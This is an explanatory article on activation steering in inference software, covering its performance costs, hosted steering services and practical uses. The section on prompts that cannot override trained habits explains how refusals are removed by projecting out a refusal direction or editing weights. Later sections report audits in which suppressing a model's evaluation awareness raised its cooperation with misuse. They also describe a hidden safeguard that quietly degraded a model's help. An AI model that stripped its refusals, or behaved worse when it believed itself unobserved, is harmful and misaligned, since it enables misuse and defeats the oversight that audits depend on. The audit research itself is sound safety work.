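A better solution is to record the addition in the graph and change only the values it adds. The software reserves an array with one row per token, and the graph adds this array to the residual stream. Before each step, the software fills each row with the right vector, or with zeros if the token's request needs no steering. For 32 tokens at one layer of gpt-oss-120b, the array would hold 92,160 numbers, or less than 0.2 megabytes at two bytes each.

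Blum and colleagues use a variation on this idea. OrigaMI records the code for several steering and monitoring methods in the graph, and a table with one bit for each request-method pair determines which rows each method changes. It can also steer conditionally. One example compares the activation at layer 12 with a stored vector and adds a refusal vector at later layers only if the two are similar enough. The result stays in GPU memory, so the graph doesn't have to stop for the CPU.

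Engines can also cut the graph at an operation that doesn't fit and resume it afterward. In an illustration by SGLang, the same computation takes 12 launches without a graph, four with cuts and one with a complete graph. Cutting slows steering because the code between the pieces still runs from Python. Blum and colleagues report that EasySteer, a steering library for vLLM, loses up to 39% of its throughput when complex interventions require these cuts.

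Giving up graphs altogether can slow generation more. When Blum and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at one layer, each new token took 154% longer than in unsteered vLLM with NNsight and 443% longer with TransformerLens, two research tools that run without graphs. With OrigaMI, it took 1.2% longer. Some of that difference probably has other causes, since TransformerLens uses its own versions of the models and lacks vLLM's other optimizations.

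Recording graphs also makes it slow to install or remove a method. Restarting vLLM to do so took 28 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and about a minute for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, and the service could not answer requests during the restart. Making new graphs took about 70% of that time. OrigaMI leaves unused methods in the graph and switches them off, which takes microseconds.

### Models split across several GPUs

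When a model is too large for one GPU, tensor parallelism can split it by giving each GPU part of every weight matrix. Each GPU computes a partial result. The GPUs then sum their partial results, so each ends up with an identical copy of the residual stream. *vLLM-Lens* therefore reads activations from only one GPU but adds a steering vector on every GPU to keep the copies identical. The vector must also be added after the partial results are summed, because if four GPUs each added it beforehand, the steering strength would quadruple.

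Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a different group of layers, so only the GPU with the steered layer needs to change anything. *vLLM-Lens* supports both arrangements. In one test, it took under four and a half minutes to run three lie detectors on 371 conversations with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, which was spread over four machines. The lie detectors only read activations, so this test gives little indication of how much computing time steering a model of that size would take.

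Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, steered split models, using four A6000 GPUs and five Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. On questions about corrigibility, self-awareness and power-seeking, the models' preference for the target answers rose steadily with steering strength. The 41-fold speed-up they advertise is for the logit lens, a way of reading which words each layer favors, not steering. The slower program in that comparison ran the model again for every layer. The speeds they list for the five models are doubtful, because the table's caption still contains a note to replace dummy values with measured results.

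### Caches shared between requests

Many requests to the same service begin with the same system prompt. With prefix caching, engines process that text once, keep its keys and values, and reuse them for every later request that begins the same way. Steering can change the stored keys and values, which may then affect later requests that are not meant to be steered.

Adding a vector to the system prompt's tokens changes the keys and values that later layers store for them. If the engine looks up cached entries by text alone, the next user with the same system prompt gets a partly steered model. The engine may also reuse entries from an unsteered request for a steered one, in which case it skips processing the prompt and never adds the vector there.

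Steering only the reply doesn't fully avoid this. When the user writes back, the first reply becomes part of the new prompt, and the engine can reuse that reply's steered keys and values even if someone has since turned the vector off.

The cache has to distinguish entries by their steering settings as well as their text. vLLM lets a request include a string called a cache salt, and requests share cache entries only if their salts match. An operator could assign a different salt to each combination of vector, strength, layer and position. Each combination would then need its own copy of the system prompt's keys and values, so a service with a hundred steering settings would benefit much less from caching than one with a single setting. Blum and colleagues list this as an open problem in OrigaMI, which can't yet apply different methods to requests that share a cached prefix.

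### Steering libraries and their speed

The older libraries don't address these problems, because they run on Transformers and are meant for researchers. The best known are steering-vectors and repeng, which compute vectors from contrasting texts, and pyreft, which trains edits such as LoReFT. IBM's toolkit, which Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) present in *AI Steerability 360*, also runs on Transformers. It divides activation steering into four parts that researchers can swap: computing the vector, choosing where to apply it, changing the activation, and deciding at each step whether to change it. It can also combine steering with prompting, fine-tuning or changes to how the model picks words, and test the combinations on the same task.

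Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built EasySteer on vLLM instead. They measured its speed on math problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and one A6000 GPU. The steering vectors were all zeros, so the replies stayed the same length and only the extra computation affected the speed. The table shows tokens per second with many requests at once.

| Steering | Replies up to 128 tokens | Replies up to 2,048 tokens |
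|---|---|---|
| None | 10,248 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 9,194 | 7,244 |
| All 28 layers | 8,991 | 7,074 |
| Three vectors at all layers | 8,307 | 6,854 |

Steering all layers lowered throughput by 12.3% for short replies and 6.5% for long ones. Steering a single layer lowered it by 10.3% and 4.2%, so most of the loss seems to come from the bookkeeping around the additions. With only one request at a time, the loss from steering all layers was larger, at 21% for short replies and 16% for long ones.

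Xu and colleagues also report that EasySteer is 10.8 times as fast as pyreft and 22.3 times as fast as repeng when generating long replies to many requests. In that test, EasySteer used continuous batching, while the older libraries used fixed batches (256 requests for pyreft and 64 for repeng), in which short replies have to wait for the longest one. With one request at a time, EasySteer was only 2.0 times as fast as pyreft and 1.6 times as fast as repeng. Most of the advantage therefore comes from vLLM's handling of many requests rather than from faster steering, but it is still a good reason to use EasySteer for a large job.

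The comparison with unsteered vLLM may also understate EasySteer's slowdown. EasySteer's sample code turns CUDA graphs off. If the benchmark did the same for both the steered and the unsteered model, the 6.5% leaves out any speed lost by running without them. This seems likely, because the unsteered model produced only 68 tokens per second for a single request, although an A6000 can read all the weights of a model this small over 200 times a second. EasySteer has since added a mode that keeps the graphs. Blum and colleagues found that, with a single vector, this mode adds about as little overhead as OrigaMI does.

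IBM's vLLM Hook had a similar history. *vLLM.hook*, a set of conference slides by Ko and Chen (2026), compares running times for a small Phi-3 model. A task took 2.67 seconds in unsteered vLLM, 2.71 seconds with steering through vLLM Hook and 25.1 seconds with steering in Transformers. As with EasySteer, the large gap between vLLM Hook and Transformers comes mainly from their different engines. Version 1, which Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe in *vLLM Hook v1*, came out on November 4, 2026. By default, it builds the steering operation into vLLM's CUDA graphs, and users who want to write ordinary hooks have to turn the graphs off. Each request can override the vector, its strength and its layers. Ko, Fang and colleagues say that steering slows decoding only slightly, but they give no figure.

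OrigaMI has the most thorough measurements. Blum and colleagues tested nine methods, some of which steer and some of which only read activations, on models with up to 123 billion parameters. Throughput fell by 1.84% on average. Projecting a direction out at every layer reduced it the most, and a detector that reads a single layer was among the methods that reduced it least. With six methods active at once, throughput fell by just under 10%.

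The published speeds for *vLLM-Lens* are for reading activations. On that task, a 30-billion-parameter model ran about 20% slower than with plain vLLM, but 8.1 times as fast as with Transformers. According to Cooney's package page, the plugin trades flexibility for speed, since adding a new kind of hook means editing its source code.

All these figures are for fixed vectors, not for slower methods such as FLAS.

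### What vLLM and SGLang include

vLLM still had no built-in way to change activations in November 2026, according to Ko and colleagues. They also write that it gives no access to internal states at all, which is too strong, because vLLM has been able to export activations since version 0.18. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains how this works. Some engines speed up decoding with a small draft model that guesses the next few tokens, and certain draft models take the main model's activations as input. vLLM's export feature sets up a fake draft model that receives the activations and saves them without guessing anything. It can save activations only for prompt tokens, and nothing it does flows back into the main model, so it can't steer.

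Researchers could still use it to collect the activations needed to compute a steering vector. The activations take up a lot of space. Schmitt-Ulms calculates 268 megabytes for an 8,000-token text and four layers of Qwen3-8B.

Schmitt-Ulms also gives a reason such features arrive slowly. Most people who run vLLM don't need activations, so the new code must not slow down or complicate the path that every request takes. This concern applies even more strongly to steering, because steering has to happen on that path.

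SGLang comes closer to built-in steering. SGLang's *Model Hooks* describes how an operator can list hooks in the server's settings for purposes such as logging and debugging. These are standard PyTorch hooks, so they can also change a layer's output. But SGLang attaches them once at startup, runs them on every pass, and offers no way to remove them later, so a simple hook would give every user the same vector. If the operator misspells a layer's name, the server logs a warning and starts anyway, without steering.

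For now, steering in either engine depends on outside code that relies on the engine's internals. vLLM presents its plugin system as a middle ground between maintaining a separate copy of the engine and getting a change accepted into it. The system makes such code easier to install, but the internals can still change. Khatri's library checks the version when it starts and accepts only vLLM 0.28, because an update could otherwise make it return wrong activations without anyone noticing.

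### Vectors that enter with the prompt

Soft prompts and steering tokens avoid most of these difficulties. They enter the model before the first layer, so the engine needs no hook and no change to its graphs.

In 2024, vLLM added support for prompt adapters, which were soft prompts that an operator loaded into the server and users selected by name. vLLM dropped this support in version 0.10, in July 2025, while removing parts of its old engine. It still has an option to send prompt embeddings, in which a request contains one vector for each token of the prompt instead of text. The user has to look up the embeddings of the ordinary words and insert the trained vectors among them.

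A request containing a soft prompt of 256 vectors for gpt-oss-120b must carry 737,280 numbers, or about 1.5 megabytes at two bytes each, whereas a written instruction usually takes up less than a kilobyte. vLLM does not accept vectors in requests by default, and its documentation advises operators to enable this only for users they trust, because vectors of the wrong size can crash the engine.

An operator who controls the model's files can more simply add the trained vectors to the embedding table as new vocabulary entries. A request can then include them by number like any other token. The engine needs no special feature for this, and prefix caching works correctly because each vector has its own token number. This method would suit the steering tokens of Radevski and colleagues particularly well because they use only one vector per behavior.

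None of this helps with prefix-tuning or cache steering, for which the software has to write to the engine's key-value cache directly.

### Packing a vector into a low-rank adapter

Engines do support one kind of per-request change to a model, the LoRA adapter. In Ko and Chen's comparison, unmodified vLLM allows adapters on the weights but no changes to activations or attention. An adapter adds the product of two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, to a weight matrix $W$, so that an input $x$ gives

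$$y = Wx + BAx$$

Different requests in a batch can use different adapters. Blum and colleagues point out that this is easier for an engine than general steering because every adapter does the same calculation with different numbers.

A steering vector can be disguised as an adapter of the smallest possible size. Take the last matrix of a layer's feed-forward network, whose output goes straight into the residual stream. Let $B$ be the steering vector times its strength, $c\,s$, and let $A$ be a single row $a^{\top}$. The output becomes

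$$y = Wx + c\,(a^{\top}x)\,s$$

The change always points along $s$, as it should. But its size depends on $a^{\top}x$, which varies from token to token, whereas ordinary steering needs it to be 1 every time. An adapter has no constant term, so in general it can only come close. If $\mu$ is the average input to the matrix, choosing

$$a = \frac{\mu}{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}$$

makes $a^{\top}x$ equal 1 on average. For example, two tokens with the inputs (3, 1) and (1, −1) have the average (2, 0), which gives $a = (0.5, 0)$. The first token is then steered at 1.5 times the intended strength and the second at half of it. When inputs vary a lot around a small average, some tokens will get far too much of the vector and others will be pushed backward.

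Whether this variation matters depends on the model and layer, and it is easy to check by computing $a^{\top}x$ on some sample texts. Heyman and Vandeputte got better results at a single layer when the strength varied by token, although their method learned from data how to vary it. Training $a$ and $s$ together would do something similar and produce a very small LoRA adapter.

The workaround solves several problems because vLLM already assigns adapters to the right rows of a batch, runs them on several GPUs, and keeps their cached prefixes separate. But the adapter steers the whole prompt as well as the reply, so it can't reproduce methods that depend on position, such as steering only the last prompt token.

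If every user of a server should get the same vector, it can be built into some models exactly. These models add a constant vector, called a bias, after multiplying by a weight matrix. Adding $c\,s$ to the bias of a matrix that writes to the residual stream adds exactly that amount at every token, without extra computation. This modifies the model permanently, so changing the strength requires editing the model's files and reloading it.

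### Programs for a single user

A program that serves one person can skip most of this work, because a single user normally wants the same vectors applied to every reply. llama.cpp, a popular program for running open-weight models on personal computers, has supported steering this way since March 2024 under the name "control vectors". The user starts the program with a file that contains one vector per layer, and can set the strength and the range of layers. The repeng library can write these files.

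Steering has also reached people who run newer models at home. Goedecke wrote a post about steering vectors after seeing DwarfStar 4, which the programmer antirez built to run DeepSeek V4 Flash. Software for the V4 models must also handle their parallel residual streams, which Llama-type models lack.

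## Who can use these methods and what they are used for

Anyone with a powerful enough home computer can steer a language model with llama.cpp, yet few products use steering. For services with many users, part of the reason is that the main inference engines still don't fully support it. Most people also use closed models, whose activations they can't access. People who could steer a model may also rarely need to. If a lack of software and access were the main obstacle, steering should be common wherever both are available. The companies that own the leading models have both, and customers of a few hosted steering services did too.

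### Goedecke's argument

In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, Goedecke calls steering a "middle class" idea. Big AI companies don't need it because they can train a model to behave as they want, and ordinary users can't do it because they reach models through an API, which accepts and returns text. Only OpenAI, for example, could compute or offer steering vectors for GPT-5.5. That leaves people who run open-weight models, and Goedecke thinks no such model was good enough to be worth the effort until 2026.

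Even people with access to a model's activations can usually get what they want by prompting. A prompt also changes the activations, and its wording gives very fine control over them. DwarfStar 4 came with a steering example for verbosity, but a user can just tell the model to be brief. The benchmark results also suggest that prompting is enough for anything a short phrase can describe.

Steering would therefore be most useful for something that no prompt can achieve, perhaps making a model more intelligent. Users of older models wrote "you are an expert" in their prompts, which no longer helps because newer models already behave that way. Goedecke doubts that a vector could do better, since intelligence may involve nearly all of a model's weights. Replacing GPT-2's activations at every layer with those of a much stronger model would improve its answers, but the stronger model would be doing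 the computation.

The other candidate is knowledge that takes many tokens to express, such as familiarity with a large codebase. A vector holding that knowledge would free up space in the context window. Goedecke expects this to fail too, and notes that even fine-tuning models on a company's code has mostly been unsuccessful.

These arguments count against the most ambitious uses, but smaller gains are still possible. For example, Belitsky and colleagues got an improvement in competition math from cache steering that they did not get from a prompt.

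### Habits that prompts don't change

Readers of the post, including DwarfStar developer antirez, replied that steering can change behavior that training has fixed too firmly for a prompt to override. Their main example was refusal. Prompts can't reliably stop a model from refusing, but projecting out a refusal direction can stop the refusals. antirez describes DeepSeek V4 Flash as the first local model good enough to replace Claude or GPT for serious work, and says that vector steering allows it to be used "with more freedom". The model runs on a computer with 96 or 128 gigabytes of memory.

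Steering has this advantage over prompting, but not over training. As another reader pointed out, people already remove refusal from open-weight models by editing the weights, a practice called abliteration. According to Goedecke, antirez answered that editing the weights can damage a model's abilities more than steering, which can be applied only when needed.

The second half of that answer is stronger than the first. Suppose someone removes a direction $d$, of length one, from every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

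$$W' = W - d\,(d^{\top} W)$$

If the embeddings and any constant terms get the same treatment, no part of the model can write along $d$. This has the same effect as projecting $d$ out during the run, after the embeddings and after every attention and feed-forward block, so it must do the same damage. Steering does less harm only if it covers fewer layers or tokens, or if the user turns it off for requests that the model wouldn't have refused.

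Some people want to remove a model's refusals because they get in the way of harmless work, and others because they want help with something harmful. A company that sells access to a closed model therefore has a reason not to let customers change the model's activations freely.

### Did use grow after the post?

Goedecke published the post on May 16, 2026, and predicted that any practical applications should appear within six months, or by mid-November. During that time, IBM released version 1 of vLLM Hook, and FLAS and DIAL narrowed the gap with prompting. But new tools and papers like these don't show how many people steer models, and they are weak evidence that the practical applications have arrived.

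Ostermann and colleagues counted how often abstracts from 2020 to 2025 at major language-processing and machine-learning conferences mentioned different ways of adapting models. Steering's share grew, fine-tuning's share fell, and prompting became the main focus.

One large developer considered steering for a product that summer. Anthropic's original system card for Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, described a hidden safeguard against requests for help with developing frontier language models. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, which lists steering vectors as one possible way to make the model less effective, along with changes to the prompt and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The passage does not specify which method Anthropic used, so it does not prove that the product ever used a steering vector.

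Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or say that it won't. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic apologized, and by June 11 the company had changed the safeguard. The revised *System Card* (2026) describes a classifier that detects such requests. Anthropic's apps then send the request to an Opus model and notify the user. Ostermann and colleagues had warned that steering during use can make it harder to establish who or what is responsible for a model's behavior. The Fable safeguard would have raised that problem whichever hidden method Anthropic chose.

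### Hosted services for steering

Developers could in principle steer closed models through an API. By July 2024, Anthropic was taking applications for a Beta Steering API, which let selected developers adjust some of Claude's internal features. The terms allowed experiments but not production systems or apps for customers, and Anthropic could withdraw access at any time. It is unclear whether the beta led to anything more.

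Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried to build a business on steering open-weight models. Its November 2024 post, *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, described how a developer could set how concise replies are on a continuous scale, adjust the style for ten groups of customers without maintaining ten prompts, or make a service agent offer larger discounts when the customer seemed angry. Goodfire presented steering as an addition to prompting and recommended fine-tuning for teaching a model new facts.

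Continuous control is the best supported of these claims, since DIAL also adjusted a concept's strength more smoothly with steering than with prompts. The other two are less convincing because ten sets of feature strengths also need maintenance and testing, and an ordinary prompt can specify how a model should treat angry customers.

In December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, an API that ran models such as Llama 3.3 70B and gave customers access to the models' features. Goodfire named the retailer Rakuten and the safety group Apollo Research among its early users. In February 2026, the company announced that it had deprecated the API and its demonstration interface, but gave no reason.

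Goodfire has continued to steer models itself, and the same month it described steering Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, in the middle of its reasoning. But its newer product, Silico, is a platform for training and debugging models. Silico costs enterprise customers $1,000 per seat per month, and Goodfire's research projects for individual clients can cost over a million dollars, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

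At least one hosted service still offers steering. As of December 2026, Neuronpedia's *Steering* documents an API that returns a steered and an unsteered reply to the same prompt. Users can choose from a library of features or upload their own vectors, such as ones made from contrasting texts. Besides adding a vector, they can rescale the part of an activation that lies along it or cap how far the activation goes in that direction. The limit of 240 requests an hour is enough for experiments but far too low for most products. The service covers only certain open-weight models, and its examples use small versions of Gemma 2.

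Goodfire withdrew the Ember API even though customers had the software and access they needed for over a year, which suggests that demand for steering was weak. But to steer a model, customers had to give up a stronger one that they could only prompt. A steering API for a leading model would test demand more fairly, and Anthropic's beta was too restricted to do this.

### How much a prompt costs

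Papers often present steering as more efficient than prompting because the vector takes up no space in the context. This does save space, but only a little if the prompt is short. Wu (2025) argues this in *On representation steering*, despite having led the development of RePS, one of the better steering methods.

Wu's figures for the memory that steering prompts use are inconsistent. In one place, a 100-token prompt takes up about 2.5% of the key-value cache in a 4,096-token context, but in another, prompts of 50 to 400 tokens add less than 0.06% to both the cache and the computation once the context exceeds 4,000 tokens. The 2.5% figure is about right, because 100 tokens out of 4,096 take up 2.4% of the cache if every token takes up the same space.

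The computation needs a fuller correction. Wu's example is a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, but the formulas use keys and values of only 64 numbers, as if each layer had a single attention head. Counting all the heads of a typical older model of this size, each layer stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each. One token therefore takes up

$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 32 = 262{,}144$$

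numbers in the cache. To generate a new token, the model uses each of these numbers in one multiplication, so a 100-token prompt adds about 26 million multiplications. The model needs about 7 billion for its weights, including the feed-forward networks that Wu's formula leaves out, and another 1.1 billion to attend to 4,096 tokens. The table gives the resulting shares.

| Method, in a context of 4,096 tokens | Share of the cache's size | Share of the computation for each new token |
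|---|---|---|
| 100-token prompt | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| 400-token prompt | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| One steering vector | 0.0004% | 0.00005% |

The vector uses thousands of times less memory than a prompt, but a user would hardly notice a saving of 0.3%. Newer models share keys and values among attention heads, which makes the whole cache smaller but leaves a prompt's share of it about the same.

These shares leave out the work of processing the prompt. For 100 tokens, this takes about as many calculations as generating 100 more tokens, but much less time, because the model can process prompt tokens in parallel. If every request starts with the same instruction, prefix caching removes nearly all of this work. The engine can also keep one copy of the instruction's keys and values for all requests. At two bytes per number, the keys and values for 100 tokens take up 52 megabytes, or about one megabyte per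 request if 50 simultaneous requests share them. The model still has to attend to the cached tokens, so the 0.3% remains.

A vector could save the most computation and memory by replacing long demonstrations that differ for each user. In Wu's example model, 10,000 tokens of demonstrations would add 2.6 billion multiplications to every new token, more than a third of what the weights require, and take up 5.2 gigabytes of memory. Caching lets many users share that memory if they all need the same demonstrations, but not if each user has different ones. Replacing long demonstrations is also harder than replacing a request for politeness, because the vector would have to preserve much more information.

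Wu thinks steering is easier to justify when someone may try to override the prompt, as in the RePS tests, where users told the model to disregard its instructions.

### Demonstrations and safety research

The best-known use of steering was a demonstration rather than a practical product. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk for a day to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers had greatly strengthened a sparse-autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought nearly every conversation back to the bridge. This showed that the feature affected what the model wrote and gave many people their first experience of a steered model.

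Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors had the more practical aim of monitoring and controlling a model's character. Chen and colleagues used small open-weight models to compute vectors for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They measured how far a model's activations lay along each vector to detect changes in its character and to find training examples likely to cause such changes. They also added the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removed it afterward. Because the vector already supplied the trait, fine-tuning built less of it into the weights. This use of steering to improve training fits Goedecke's view that developers prefer to train their models.

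Developers also steer models to test them before release. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so good results can be misleading. A prompt can't easily solve this, because telling a model that it isn't being tested raises the possibility that it is. Auditors with access to the model's activations can instead suppress the directions associated with being tested and see whether its behavior changes.

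Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) includes this kind of experiment, both in scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving and in longer conversations with an auditor. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the main finding from Anthropic's card for that model, released the next year. Suppressing the model's awareness that it was being evaluated modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behavior, especially cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, but had limited effects on the other evaluations.

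Anthropic gave two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than in obvious tests. Alternatively, asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case suppressing that question would make it less careful than it ever is in practice. Zvi thinks it should not be hard to find out which is true. The steering also reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but generally had little effect on its unspoken awareness, so a steered model may still recognize a test without mentioning it.

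The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same weights, again includes tests with evaluation awareness suppressed. Anthropic also steered Mythos 5 against "grader awareness", internal signs that the model is thinking about how its work will be graded. This changed how the model communicated during coding tasks.

Steering suits audits unusually well because the auditors own the model, need the change only briefly, and can discard replies that the vector has damaged. They also learn from unexpected changes in the model's behavior, which would count as defects in a product.

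### Ramp's experiment

Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* describes a similar demonstration by Ramp, which sells expense-management software. Visitors to Steer name a concept and chat with a model steered to keep bringing it up. When the concept is expense management and a visitor asks about the weather, the model compares the weather to reimbursement cycles.

For each concept, the software averages the differences within about 70 pairs of sentences. One pair contrasts tracking receipts with tracking workouts, so that only the topic changes. Ramp first used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which tended to switch to Mandarin mid-reply when the vector was too strong. Strengths tuned for one concept also failed on others. The company then moved to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, whose output stayed in English and broke down more gradually.

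Ramp chose which layers to steer by testing eight sets of layers at five strengths, with four concepts and eight prompts. A language model judged the 1,280 replies. Steering five widely spaced layers worked best, with no unusable replies at 0.75, the highest strength tested. Steering 12 consecutive late layers at 0.55 made 83% of replies unusable.

Ramp Labs attributes this to the type of attention in the five layers, which attend to the whole text, while most of Gemma 3's layers attend only to the last 1,024 tokens. But the comparison also changed the number and depth of the layers. At the same strength, steering 12 layers adds more than twice as many vectors as steering five. A vector added at a layer with short-range attention also stays in the residual stream and soon reaches a layer that attends to the whole text. The experiment was good enough for choosing Steer's settings, the only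 purpose Ramp claims for it, but it does not establish that the type of attention matters.

Steer was also difficult to run, because Ramp could not justify keeping GPUs on standby for a project that earned no money, and loading the model from scratch took one to two minutes. Saving an image of the GPU's memory with the model already loaded cut the wait to between 5 and 12 seconds. Ramp describes the project as a way to build skill in interpretability, and it doesn't report using steering in its expense software.

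### Steering compared with fine-tuning

Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering should be treated as a way of adapting models, alongside prompting and fine-tuning, and not only as a research tool. They rate each approach on eight criteria, based on earlier studies. The table gives their ratings for three of the criteria in words. "Specific" means that the method changes the intended behavior and little else.

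| Method | Reversible | Needs little data | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
| Full fine-tuning | No | No | No |
| LoRA | Yes | Mixed | Mixed |
| Vectors from differences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trained vectors | Yes | Mixed | Yes |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Yes | No | Yes |

Reversibility is a clear advantage of steering over full fine-tuning. It is less of an advantage over LoRA, because an inference engine can also switch adapters on and off for each request. Steering can still change more quickly, since the software can use a different strength at every token.

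The ratings overstate how much less data vectors need. Braun and colleagues found that vectors made from only a few examples were unstable, and on AxBench, LoRA scored much higher than difference of means when both used the same example replies. A vector takes less computation to make, but it doesn't necessarily make better use of a few examples.

Ostermann and colleagues' ratings for specificity are the hardest to accept. Bao and colleagues' vectors left Gemma almost unable to solve math problems when added at every token, but did less harm when added at only four tokens. Specificity therefore depends on how someone steers, and can't be assumed for the method as a whole. Ostermann and colleagues call their ratings indicative and list side effects from overlapping concepts as an open problem.

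They suggest that future models could be designed with control points. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* goes further and argues that reliable, fine-grained control requires a model built for it, a view that favors the company's own approach.

For current models, Ostermann and colleagues recommend changing the weights when a new behavior should be permanent and apply everywhere, prompting for quick experiments and particular tasks, and steering for changes that are temporary or depend on the situation. Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested during an audit and turning off refusal for some requests both fit that last description. A company that wants its assistant to be polite in every conversation can write a prompt or train the model.
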